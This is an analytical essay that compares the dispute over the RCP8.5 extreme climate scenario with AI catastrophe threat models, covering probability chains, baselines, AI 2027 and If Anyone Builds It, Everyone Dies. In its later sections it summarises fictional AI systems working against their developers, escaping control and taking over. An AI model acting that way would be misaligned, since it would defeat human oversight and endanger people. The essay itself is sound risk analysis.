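# Checking long chains of reasoning in AI catastrophe arguments: lessons from the dispute over extreme emissions scenarios

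## Scenarios, threat models and the question of how to check them

RCP8.5 is a scenario of very high greenhouse-gas emissions that climate researchers published in 2011. In it, coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100, and by then the planet is nearly 5°C warmer than before industrialization. For about fifteen years scientists, officials and journalists often presented it as "business as usual", which many readers took to mean where the world was heading. In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the world's climate models published a new set without emissions that high, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026). The group wrote that such emissions "have become implausible", as quoted in the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

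Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe also describe possible futures, and some people assign those futures high probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Both figures are informally called P(doom), but they are estimates of different outcomes, because things can go really badly without humans going extinct. Axios notes that "doom" is a catch-all for several paths, including people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control.

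Climate researchers treated RCP8.5, an extreme emissions scenario, as the expected future and took well over a decade to correct the mistake. People arguing about AI catastrophe could make the same mistake, so we need a way to check their arguments. Any test has to apply to reassuring arguments too, because people can just as easily mistake a comfortable future for the expected one. It also has to start by defining its terms, because much of the trouble with RCP8.5 came from confusion over what kind of claim it was.

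### Five words for the future

A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future, which by itself carries no probability. A café owner planning the next year might suppose that a chain opens across the road in March and takes a third of her customers, then work out what follows for staff, stock and rent. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, preferably with odds. She might forecast that takings will most likely be about £200,000, with a one in ten chance that they fall below £170,000. A *baseline* is the future she assumes if she takes no new action, and she needs it to measure what an action would achieve. If she is thinking of buying a second oven, the baseline is next year's takings without it.

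*Business as usual* is an easily misread label for a baseline. The café owner uses it for her projected earnings without the oven, but her bank manager takes it to mean what she expects to earn, even though she has already ordered the oven. Finally, a *stress test* is a deliberately severe scenario, which need not be likely, used to show what would break. For example, the owner might ask whether the café could still pay its rent if roadworks closed the street for three months.

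These claims fail in different ways, so it matters which one someone is making. The owner's forecasts are bad if takings keep falling outside the range she gave. Her stress test isn't discredited if the street stays open all year. Her baseline is wrong if she misjudged what a year without the oven would bring, but that is hard to find out once she has bought the oven, because the year without it never happens.

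Climate researchers have published most of these distinctions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Planners in other fields use scenarios in a similar way. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a study of scenarios in climate, energy and law, cites disaster planning and British government guidance that analysts should test their models under a variety of scenarios. It also cites a 2011 European Union energy plan whose scenarios started from the goal of cutting emissions by at least 80 percent by 2050. Scenarios that start from a goal describe what it would require, without estimating the probability of reaching it.

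The word "plausible" in the IPCC's definition still implies a weak judgement about probability, which evidence can overturn. According to Hausfather, the designers of the new climate scenarios assign no likelihood to any of them and judge only that all are plausible. RCP8.5's emissions stopped being plausible, but this was not a failed forecast, since its makers never issued it as one. For anyone who had used it as a baseline, there was also the question of whether those emissions had ever been a sensible picture of a world without new policy.

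The notion of a baseline has been less clear. IPCC (2014) describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" that show emissions without further policy effort, for comparison with scenarios in which governments do more. But according to the same entry, people also used "baseline" interchangeably with "no policy scenario", even though a world that keeps its existing climate policies differs from one that has none. A later IPCC definition of business as usual, which California's utilities regulator reprints in its *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* (CPUC, 2023), assumes no policies beyond those now in place and social and economic development consistent with recent trends. The second assumption comes close to a forecast, since most people would understandably call a world with unchanged policy and continuing trends the expected future.

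According to both IPCC entries, the term has lost favour. The University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes a warning the IPCC had made by 2022 that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but should not be presented as business as usual. The new set no longer includes worlds without climate policy. Its medium scenario assumes that policy stays as it was in 2025, and the designers say that even this one "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". They offer it as a benchmark for measuring the effect of stronger or weaker policy. The high scenario explores a rollback of present policy. Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of how researchers used RCP8.5, quotes the designers as saying that this would take a "deep political, technological, and structural deviation from current trends".

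Careful definitions have not stopped people from calling scenarios forecasts. On September 22, 2026, *The New York Times* ran an op-ed by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells that called the new scenarios a round of "forecasts". Pielke (2026) objected the next day, in *Fool Us Once*, that the climate science community had issued no forecasts. He was right about the word, and Hausfather's own explainer, published three weeks earlier, supports him.

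The opposite mistake is to reject a stress test because nobody expects the scenario to happen. In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed to remove RCP8.5 and its successor from the US National Climate Assessment, partly on the ground that RCP8.5 is not an expected emissions scenario. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) called the proposal a serious mistake. Whatever the other arguments for or against removal, this one is weak, because it is a good objection to a forecast but not to a stress test.

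### How a climate projection is built

A climate projection is a chain of calculations. It starts with assumptions about population, income, the cost of technology and government policy. Modellers feed these into an integrated assessment model, a computer simulation of the energy system and the economy, to calculate emissions. The emissions that the oceans and land don't absorb build up in the air, which raises the concentrations of greenhouse gases. Climate models are then used to calculate how much warming those concentrations would cause, and other researchers estimate the damage from that warming.

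The high scenario in the new set assumes a fragmented world of rival regions, with emissions reaching 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100. Hausfather ran those emissions through a simple climate model 841 times, each time with different settings consistent with what scientists know about the climate. He got a middle estimate of 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range from 2.6°C to 4.4°C. The assumptions about society also affect how much harm that warming would do. The designers found that a world of rapid, fossil-fuelled growth would give similar emissions, but they chose the fragmented one because its people would find it harder to adapt, which made it more useful for studying high-end risk.

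The "8.5" in RCP8.5 refers to radiative forcing, which sits in the middle of the chain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do 'Future Climate Scenarios' Shape Climate Science and Inform Policy?* explains radiative forcing as the change in the atmosphere's energy balance caused by heat-trapping emissions. The Earth takes in energy as sunlight and loses it to space as heat. Greenhouse gases hold some of that heat back, so more energy arrives than leaves until the planet has warmed enough to restore the balance. In RCP8.5, forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, relative to pre-industrial times. That is about the power of one household LED bulb running continuously on every square metre of the globe, or some 3.5 percent of the roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square metre that the Earth absorbs on average.

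The number in the name of a Representative Concentration Pathway (RCP) gives the level of forcing reached, without specifying how the world gets there. The IPCC notes that the designers deliberately separated these pathways from any particular account of society, so that researchers could pair one level of forcing with several accounts. The next generation of scenarios includes the account in the name. SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth "shared socioeconomic pathway", which has fossil-fuelled growth, with the same 8.5 watts per square metre. Scenarios with the same forcing number can still differ. RCP8.5 gives slightly more warming than SSP5-8.5 despite lower carbon dioxide emissions, because it includes much more methane and nitrous oxide.

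Probabilities appear in this chain only from the middle onwards. The range from 2.6°C to 4.4°C expresses uncertainty about how the climate would respond if emissions followed the high scenario, not about whether they will. Under the medium scenario, there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Without that condition, the statement would be a forecast for the planet, which nobody has calculated. The dispute over RCP8.5 concerned the first link, from society to emissions, where no probabilities existed, so the headline could mislead even if the physics further down the chain were entirely sound.

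### Threat models and the chain rule

In writing on AI risk, the counterpart to the climate chain is a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. Each step is a *stage*. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is an early published example. It concerns an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. In the fifth stage, the AI uses a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead big enough to overpower everybody else, to cause a major global catastrophe. The paper assumes that the mere existence of an AI with such an advantage is not yet a catastrophe. It is useful to separate having the power to do enormous harm from doing it, because an argument that treats them as one stage leaves out a step that somebody might dispute.

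The probability that belongs to each stage is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For three events the rule for combining them, known as the chain rule, is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a traveller has to change planes. Let A be the event that her first flight arrives more than an hour late, B that she misses her connection, and C that no later flight that day has a free seat. Out of 1,000 such journeys, the first flight is this late in 200, so P(A) is 0.2. Half of those 200 travellers miss the connection, so P(B given A) is 0.5. Of those 100, 40 find no seat, so P(C given A and B) is 0.4. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, which matches the 40 travellers in 1,000 who spend the night at the airport.

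The answer depends heavily on the conditions. Across all 1,000 journeys, including the punctual ones, perhaps 12 percent of travellers miss their connection, and later flights are full only 10 percent of the time. Using these overall rates instead of the conditional ones gives 0.2 × 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.0024, which is about seventeen times too low. Late arrivals cause missed connections, and the storm that delayed the first plane has also filled later flights with other stranded travellers.

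The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) as P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Substituting these into the right-hand side cancels everything except P(A and B and C). People can therefore disagree only about the probabilities used, or about whether the outcome requires all three events.

In a *conjunctive model*, the outcome needs every listed stage to occur, so it can be no more likely than the least likely stage. In a *disjunctive model*, any one of several routes is enough, so the outcome is at least as likely as the most likely route, though combining the routes' probabilities also takes care. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an AI example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions together, while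 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks any of several conditions could cause it. Both are simplifications, as the same entry points out, and real disasters mix the two. For example, the traveller sleeps at the airport if she loses her passport, or if her flight is late, she misses the connection and there are no seats.

The similarity between the two kinds of chain has limits. A climate chain passes along amounts, so halving emissions still leaves some warming and some damage. The stages of an AI threat model mostly either happen or don't, and a stage that fails stops that route. The later climate links also rest on physics that scientists can check against measurements. Almost every stage of an AI threat model instead resembles the first climate link, which concerns what people and institutions will do, and some stages are harder still to check because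 they involve machines nobody has built yet. AI scenarios also don't always disclaim prediction as climate scenarios do. *AI 2027*, a detailed and widely read story of rapid AI progress, presents itself as one of many possible futures but also names "predictive accuracy" as its goal.

### Earlier comparisons of climate and AI

People have compared the two fields before, mostly as movements or as political problems. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer with a long career in climate work, draws five lessons for AI safety, including not to turn a target into an imaginary cliff edge and not to rely on fear. It mentions in passing that some worst-case warming scenarios have been dropped, partly because of China's build-out of clean energy, but does not make this one of its lessons. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, finds a shared concern with points of no return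 and argues that politics holds both fields back more than technology does. Researchers in a commentary summarised by the Stockholm Environment Institute connect the fields differently, in that they want climate scenarios to take account of AI as a technology.

No published work appears to use the dispute over RCP8.5 to examine AI threat models, so critics have not yet had the chance to find faults in the comparison made here. Some likely faults can be seen in existing essays. Dahlgren thinks the effects of advanced AI are less well understood than those of warming. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that climate policy had the support of years of accumulated evidence and scientific consensus, which AI safety may not have time to build. Climate researchers could retire a scenario partly because they had a decade of emissions data and falling energy prices to compare it with.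 Several stages in an AI threat model have no such record, and one may come too late to be useful.

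## How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual, and how it was retired

RCP8.5 came out of an effort to solve a scheduling problem. In 2007 the IPCC asked researchers for a new set of scenarios. The specialists who build them, mostly economists and energy modellers, didn't have time to develop complete new ones before the climate modellers needed something to run, so they split the job. They reviewed 324 published scenarios, chose four that covered the whole range of radiative forcing, and left the matching accounts of society until later. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) recalls that his colleagues needed little more than a low path, something in the middle and a worst case, which he sums up as "Burn it all!" How the world might reach that worst case was a secondary concern for them.

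### A crowded world running on coal

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao, Krey and colleagues, 2011) describes the world assumed in the worst case. Most of it comes from a storyline that the IPCC published in 2000. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Incomes grow slowly, to about $20,000 per person in 2005 dollars, and countries trade little energy or technology, so each relies on the fuel it has. The energy used per dollar of output falls by only 0.5 percent a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Demand for energy almost triples, and fossil fuels meet most of it. Governments clean up air pollution but adopt no climate policy.

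Coal dominates in this scenario partly because renewable energy stays expensive. Riahi and colleagues assumed that renewables would have learning rates below 10 percent, meaning that their cost would fall by less than 10 percent each time the world's total capacity doubled. Differences in learning rate that look small can determine which fuel a scenario relies on most over the century, because they compound. Ten doublings cut the cost to 35 percent of its starting level at a learning rate of 10 percent, but to 11 percent at a rate of 20 percent, which is roughly what solar panels have achieved over the decades.

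The other assumption was about supply. As easily reached oil runs short, people in the scenario turn to tar sands, oil shale and liquid fuel made from coal, and they extract far more fossil fuel than the reserves known in 2011. Coal use grows almost tenfold by 2100. Later writers usually say fivefold, most likely because they count from a later year. World coal use rose by more than half between 2000 and 2013, mostly in China, so the same end point is a smaller multiple of the later figure.

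None of this looked absurd at the time. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that global emissions had grown by 30 percent in a decade and electric cars barely existed. But RCP8.5 was an outlier, at around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios published at the time. Most of those baselines projected emissions of 55 to 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, close to RCP6, the second-highest of the four pathways. A few were as low as RCP4.5.

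The "90th percentile" describes RCP8.5's rank among the scenarios that modellers chose to publish, so it shouldn't be read as a one-in-ten chance. If one team had published another hundred coal-heavy variants, RCP8.5 would have moved towards the middle of the ranking without anything in the world having changed.

### How the label stuck

In the founding paper, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case", by which they meant that it was cautious about progress in income and efficiency. They also said in the abstract that it had the highest emissions of the four pathways. Anyone who read the whole paper would have understood that this was one possible version of business as usual, near the top of the range, but people who needed a short name for a line on a graph could easily lose that qualification.

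The make-up of the set encouraged this, because its designers classed only RCP8.5 simply as a baseline. They classed RCP4.5 and RCP6 as scenarios in which forcing stabilises, and RCP2.6 as one of deep emission cuts. RCP6 could have served as a medium baseline, but RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for anyone looking for "the world without climate policy". Hausfather and colleagues also blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The accounts of society that might have prompted questions about RCP8.5's coal assumptions were not ready for climate modelling until the next round of scenarios, around 2016.

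By then the label had reached official assessments. In discussing which scenario was more likely, the US government's 2018 Fourth National Climate Assessment stated that the acceleration in emissions over the previous 15 to 20 years had been consistent with higher scenarios such as RCP8.5, although growth had begun to slow after 2014. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *When less warming means more fear*, the assessment presented RCP8.5, with about 4.3°C of warming, as where the world was heading, and RCP4.5, with about 2.8°C, as the result of successful climate policy.

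That comparison would be flawed even if RCP8.5 had been a sensible forecast. Four teams produced the four pathways, each with its own assumptions about population and income, so the 1.5°C gap between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 reflects those and other differences as well as the effect of climate policy. Riahi and colleagues had shown a better method in 2011. They took their own high-population, coal-heavy scenario, RCP8.5, and added only emissions limits, which brought forcing down to 6, 4.5 and 2.6 watts per square metre. The differences between those cases and RCP8.5 show the effect of policy, at least within one model.

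Journalists repeated what scientists had told them. David Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2022 that only a few years earlier most scientists had been warning that business as usual would bring four or even five degrees of warming. Schmidt, who is dismissive of most critics of RCP8.5, says that consultants and banks have used the successor scenarios "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that one particular pathway was the most likely.

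### The critics and the defence

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made the first sustained criticism of RCP8.5 in 2017. They questioned whether the world's recoverable deposits could supply as much coal as the scenario required. Their argument did not depend on any new climate policy, so if it was right, the scenario had been flawed since it was published.

Two years later, Hausfather and Ritchie wrote that business as usual now meant about 3°C of warming, rather than 4 or 5°C. They attributed the change to progress in cutting emissions and to the discovery that the coal boom of the 2000s was not typical of the longer run. Writing in *Nature* in January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that falling clean-energy costs and a plateau in coal use were making RCP8.5 less plausible every year. Schmidt,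 who had already written about worst cases, responded the next day in *BAU wow wow* (2020), observing that researchers need to reassess their scenarios every few years as knowledge improves.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy published the best-known defence that August, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They pointed out that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, so it is fair to check a scenario by its running total. From 2005 to 2020, RCP8.5's total was within 1 percent of actual emissions, closer than any of the other three pathways. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match out to mid-century for emissions under the policies governments had adopted or announced.

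The first result is correct, but it is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The next closest scenario was RCP2.6, the pathway of deep emission cuts, which was about 7 percent too low. Fifteen years of data can't do much to separate the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios when both come that close. All four scenarios started from nearly the same point, so they were always going to look alike at first. The world also emitted only about 600 billion tonnes in those 15 years, at roughly 40 billion a year. SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, has it emitting some 7,600 billion between 2024 and 2100, and nearly all the coal use that makes the scenario extreme comes after the 15 years compared.

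Hausfather and Peters replied that the match also depended heavily on emissions from land use, such as forest clearance, which are very uncertain. Fossil-fuel emissions, which account for almost all of RCP8.5's later growth, were already below the scenario's level. Opposite errors can produce an accurate total, but there was no reason to expect them to keep cancelling out until 2100. Schwalm and colleagues had a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study the next decade or two, but their evidence showed very little about the end of the century.

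In 2021 Pielke and Ritchie argued that climate researchers had misused scenarios for more than a decade, both by treating an extreme one as the likeliest future without climate policy and by comparing projections from worlds that differed in more than policy. Looking back on that work in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, Pielke (2026) compares this misuse to asking for tomorrow's weather for a picnic and getting an excellent forecast for Mars. The comparison goes a little too far, because a climate model run under RCP8.5 does show how the Earth would respond to a great deal of greenhouse gas, which some researchers wanted to know.

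The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report described the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 as low in its volume on physical science (2021), in light of developments in the energy sector. Its volume on cutting emissions (2022) said that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" since the previous report but could not be ruled out. Yet much of the IPCC's evidence still rested on SSP5-8.5, because modellers had chosen it years earlier for the climate simulations behind both volumes.

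### What ScenarioMIP announced in 2026

ScenarioMIP, rather than the IPCC, finally dropped such emissions. It is the scenario group of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which climate-modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. The World Climate Research Programme organises that project, and the IPCC assesses its results. President Trump nevertheless announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted being wrong, a claim that McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) corrected in *Factcheck*. ScenarioMIP's two scientific leads are Keywan Riahi, who had led the 2011 paper on RCP8.5, and Detlef van Vuuren, lead author of the April 2026 paper.

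Van Vuuren and colleagues made a narrower claim than most of the coverage suggested. They said that the high emission levels of the previous round, "quantified by SSP5-8.5", had become implausible for the 21st century because of the trend in the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and the recent path of emissions. They cited the 2020 *Nature* article in support. They used "plausible" to mean having more than a negligible likelihood, called this a subjective judgement and acknowledged that the future might fall outside their range. They also found that many of the previous round's low scenarios no longer fitted what had happened, so the range shrank at both ends.

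Pielke says that ScenarioMIP also declared SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the old scenarios, implausible, but the sentence on implausibility names only SSP5-8.5. His reading is a fair inference, since the designers meant their new high scenario to be "as high as plausible" and its carbon dioxide emissions are about a quarter lower than those of SSP3-7.0. But he presents this inference as ScenarioMIP's own declaration, and it depends on treating the top of the new range as a firm boundary, which the designers declined to do.

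The April paper gave illustrative figures, and the final ones were lower still. ScenarioMIP had posted data for climate modellers to run that same month, in *Documentation for the CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions dataset* (2026), but the final totals drew wider notice only on July 15, when *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compared them with the illustrative figures. The full data became public on September 1. Hausfather's totals are a little higher than Pielke's because they include land use and start in 2024, while Pielke counts only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

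| | SSP5-8.5 | New high scenario, April | New high scenario, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide to 2100, billion tonnes (Pielke) | 7,380 | 4,349 | 3,438 |
| All carbon dioxide, 2024–2100, billion tonnes (Hausfather) | about 7,600 | – | 3,820 |
| Carbon dioxide emitted in the year 2100, billion tonnes (Hausfather) | 126 | – | 55 |
| Warming by 2100, middle estimate | 4.6°C | about 3.4°C | 3.3°C |

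By either measure, the new worst case has about half the emissions of the old one. Hausfather also ran the highest scenario from each of the three previous rounds through the same simple climate model, and each gave between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming. The new round is the first of the four in which the top of the range has come down.

Schmidt thinks none of this deserved headlines. He argues that each round of modelling gets new scenarios because the old ones drift away from what has happened and because the questions change. He calls the claim that the update was an admission of error "bad faith BS". He also defends how modellers used the high scenarios. To describe a world 4°C warmer, the IPCC averaged results from many models at the point when each reached 4°C, and in practice only SSP5-8.5 made enough of them warm that much. Ice-sheet researchers had a different reason to use a high scenario.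 Even under RCP8.5, none of their models melted Greenland as fast as satellites had observed, so putting in too much warming might produce a more realistic amount of melting.

These are good reasons to run the scenario. Pielke wrote in a comment under Schmidt's post that there are "plenty of legitimate scientific uses" for extreme scenarios, and that he has said so since 2000. So the two agree about more than their tone suggests. Schmidt is less convincing on timing. He says that doubts about the high scenarios came many years after every model that would use them had finished running. But Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published in 2017, and by van Vuuren and colleagues' account the last round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from scenarios to finished model runs, so the warning came in the middle of that work. The slow process, which Schmidt himself complains about, is probably a better explanation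 for why the high scenarios stayed in use. He says that updating the pathways takes about a decade and that, with proper funding, researchers could do it every year.

### Never plausible, or no longer plausible?

The phrase "have become implausible" implies that the emissions were once plausible. Pielke rejects that in *No, RCP8.5 did not become implausible because of climate policy* (2026), where he writes that RCP8.5 and the other extreme scenarios "were never plausible". He thinks the claim that they became implausible is suspiciously convenient for climate scientists, though a convenient claim can still be true. As evidence, he says that RCP8.5 needed five times the world's proven coal reserves, and that coal's share of the world's energy began to fall around 2013, only two years after Riahi and colleagues had published a scenario in which it kept rising.

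The argument about reserves is less decisive than it looks. Reserves are the known deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. Resources include undiscovered deposits and deposits that cost too much to extract, some of which become reserves when prices rise or methods improve. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their new high scenario burns considerably more fossil fuel than all known reserves, though considerably less than estimated resources. If exceeding reserves were enough to disqualify a scenario, the new one would fail too. Pielke may well accept that, since he thinks the new high scenario still assumes a return to coal. For everyone else, the better question is the economic one of whether people would keep digging deeper and costlier coal for 90 years while the alternatives got cheaper. Riahi and colleagues could answer yes only because they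 had assumed that the alternatives would hardly get cheaper.

Both sides could be partly right about that assumption. People who think modellers in 2011 should have foreseen cheap solar power will say the scenario was flawed from the start, while those who think solar became cheap because governments subsidised it for decades will say the world changed, and that this progress made RCP8.5 implausible. Andrew King, who helped design the new set, takes the second view in the University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, where he calls the retirement "a sign of progress".

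Hausfather and colleagues take a position between the two. They concede that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, but maintain that a doubling was possible. In *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather likewise credits both real progress and a belated recognition that nobody had meant the high end as the most likely baseline. This position seems the most defensible. The 2017 objection to RCP8.5's coal use was already serious, and it came before most of the progress that people now credit. But the average no-policy scenario of the late 2010s led to about 3.5°C of warming, slightly more than the new worst case, so the outlook did change, even if RCP8.5 is the wrong baseline for measuring that change.

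### How much warming did progress avert?

Hausfather, Peters and Forster tried to put a number on what changed. Write H for warming by 2100 in the old high scenario, M for warming in the new medium scenario, where policy stays as it was in 2025, and B for the warming the world would have had without the policies and cheaper technology of recent years. Then:

H − M = (H − B) + (B − M)

The left-hand side is the gap between the old headline figure and the new one. Only the last bracket, B − M, is progress. The bracket before it, H − B, measures how far the old high scenario stood above the future people should have expected, so it is the correction of a mistake.

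In their figures, M is 2.8°C and the whole gap is 1.7°C, so H is about 4.5°C. For B they used the average of the baseline scenarios in the database for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, about 3.5°C. The gap therefore splits into 0.7°C from progress and a 1.0°C correction for warming that was never likely. Calling RCP8.5 business as usual sets B equal to H, which removes the correction and credits the whole 1.7°C to progress. Treating the worst case as the baseline therefore exaggerates both how bad the future looked and how much people have done to improve it.

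Nobody can observe B, and the choice of B greatly affects the estimate of progress. The lowest of the original baselines had emissions similar to RCP4.5, which the US assessment associated with about 2.8°C of warming. With that baseline as B, progress is zero. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that the true baseline could lie anywhere in the published range or outside it.

Some evidence suggests that 0.7°C is about right, or a little low. The database dates from 2022, so some of its "no policy" worlds already include cheaper clean energy, which lowers both B and the estimate. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency expected about 3.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows governments' climate policies, expected 3.6°C. The tracker's estimate for current policies has since fallen by 1°C, to 2.6°C. These checks are reassuring but not fully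 independent, because they all depend on energy modellers who were reading the same trends at the same time. An average of published scenarios also has the same weakness as the 90th percentile, because both only summarize what modellers wrote down.

The figures also shift slightly depending on which extreme scenario is used. Hausfather's September calculations put warming at 2.9°C in the medium scenario, about 4.6°C in SSP5-8.5 and 4.9°C in RCP8.5. The gap between the medium and extreme scenarios is then still 1.7°C with SSP5-8.5, but 2.0°C with its predecessor, RCP8.5. The part due to progress stays at 0.6 or 0.7°C because that estimate doesn't use the extreme scenario.

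Any precaution deserves credit only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If AI developers and governments adopt safety measures and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the measures with removing all the risk described in the most alarming threat model. Estimating what would have happened without the measures will be at least as hard for AI as it is for the climate.

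Even the 0.7°C doesn't divide neatly between governments and markets, because governments helped make solar panels cheap. Researchers at Bell Labs developed the early cells in the 1950s, and the US Department of Energy paid for more work in the 1970s. Subsidies in Japan and Germany created enough demand to bring costs down in the 1990s and 2000s, and huge Chinese investment brought them down further. Some of that spending was climate policy, and some was industrial policy or a response to oil prices. Hausfather and colleagues don't try to separate these, and they think it would be hard to isolate the effect of the Paris Agreement or any other single measure.

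## Forecast, default outcome or stress test: what AI catastrophe scenarios claim to be

People misread climate scenarios even though the scenarios have published definitions. Writing about AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the IPCC's glossary, so readers have to work out whether an author is predicting something, describing what happens if nobody intervenes, or testing what would fail under extreme conditions. Three prominent works from 2025 make different kinds of claims. *AI 2027* is mostly a forecast, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a claim about what would follow if someone built superhuman AI, and *AI as Normal Technology* offers a calmer picture of the expected future.

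### A best guess with a date in its title

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which do a year's worth of work on algorithms every week. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of officials and executives then has to decide whether to carry on, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The story has two endings, one in which they race ahead and AI takes over, and another in which they slow down and humans stay in control.

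AI 2027 calls its scenario "our best guess", which fits some parts better than others. The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely leave humans in charge. The race ending is therefore a forecast, while the slowdown ending is closer to the European Union energy plan that started from its goal. The authors also considered the story up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because until then they were mostly extending trends. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. They compare forecasting the period after AIs become more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

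The date in AI 2027 caused the most confusion. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the authors' "modal (most likely) year" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that their medians were somewhat longer. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 6 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 11 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the odds are about three to one against AGI arriving by the end of 2027.

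In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He also says that vague claims are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. That is a good reason to write in detail, but also a reason for readers not to treat the whole plot as the expected future.

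Many people read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, acknowledged in its subtitle that the year might be 2028, but few people repeat a subtitle along with the title. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicted a backlash if 2027 passed uneventfully, and expressed a wish that the scenario's caveat had appeared somewhere more visible than a footnote. When the authors published longer estimates at the end of 2025, the news site eWeek covered the change in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), a headline that treats the original date as a postponed deadline. That month, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues complained of "substantial errors" in some of the coverage.

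The title *AI 2027* lost its qualification much as "business as usual" did. But Riahi and colleagues never offered RCP8.5 as a forecast. *AI 2027* was a forecast, and readers who took it for one were wrong only about the odds. In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a similar-looking story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe *AI 2040* as "not a prediction of what will happen" but a proposal. The difference between the two titles therefore doesn't mean that the group has moved its forecast by 13 years.

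### Extinction as the default

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They don't give a date. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, that training doesn't reliably produce the goals its designers want, and that a superintelligence with other goals would take the resources people need to live.

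The book also tells a story in which an AI named Sable escapes and eventually kills everyone. The story is an illustration, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the ending but not the route. Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. *AI 2027* uses almost the same comparison to admit how uncertain the later part of its story is. Still, *AI 2027* is offered as a forecast, so a flaw in its plot counts against it in a way that a flaw in Sable's plan doesn't count against the book's main claim.

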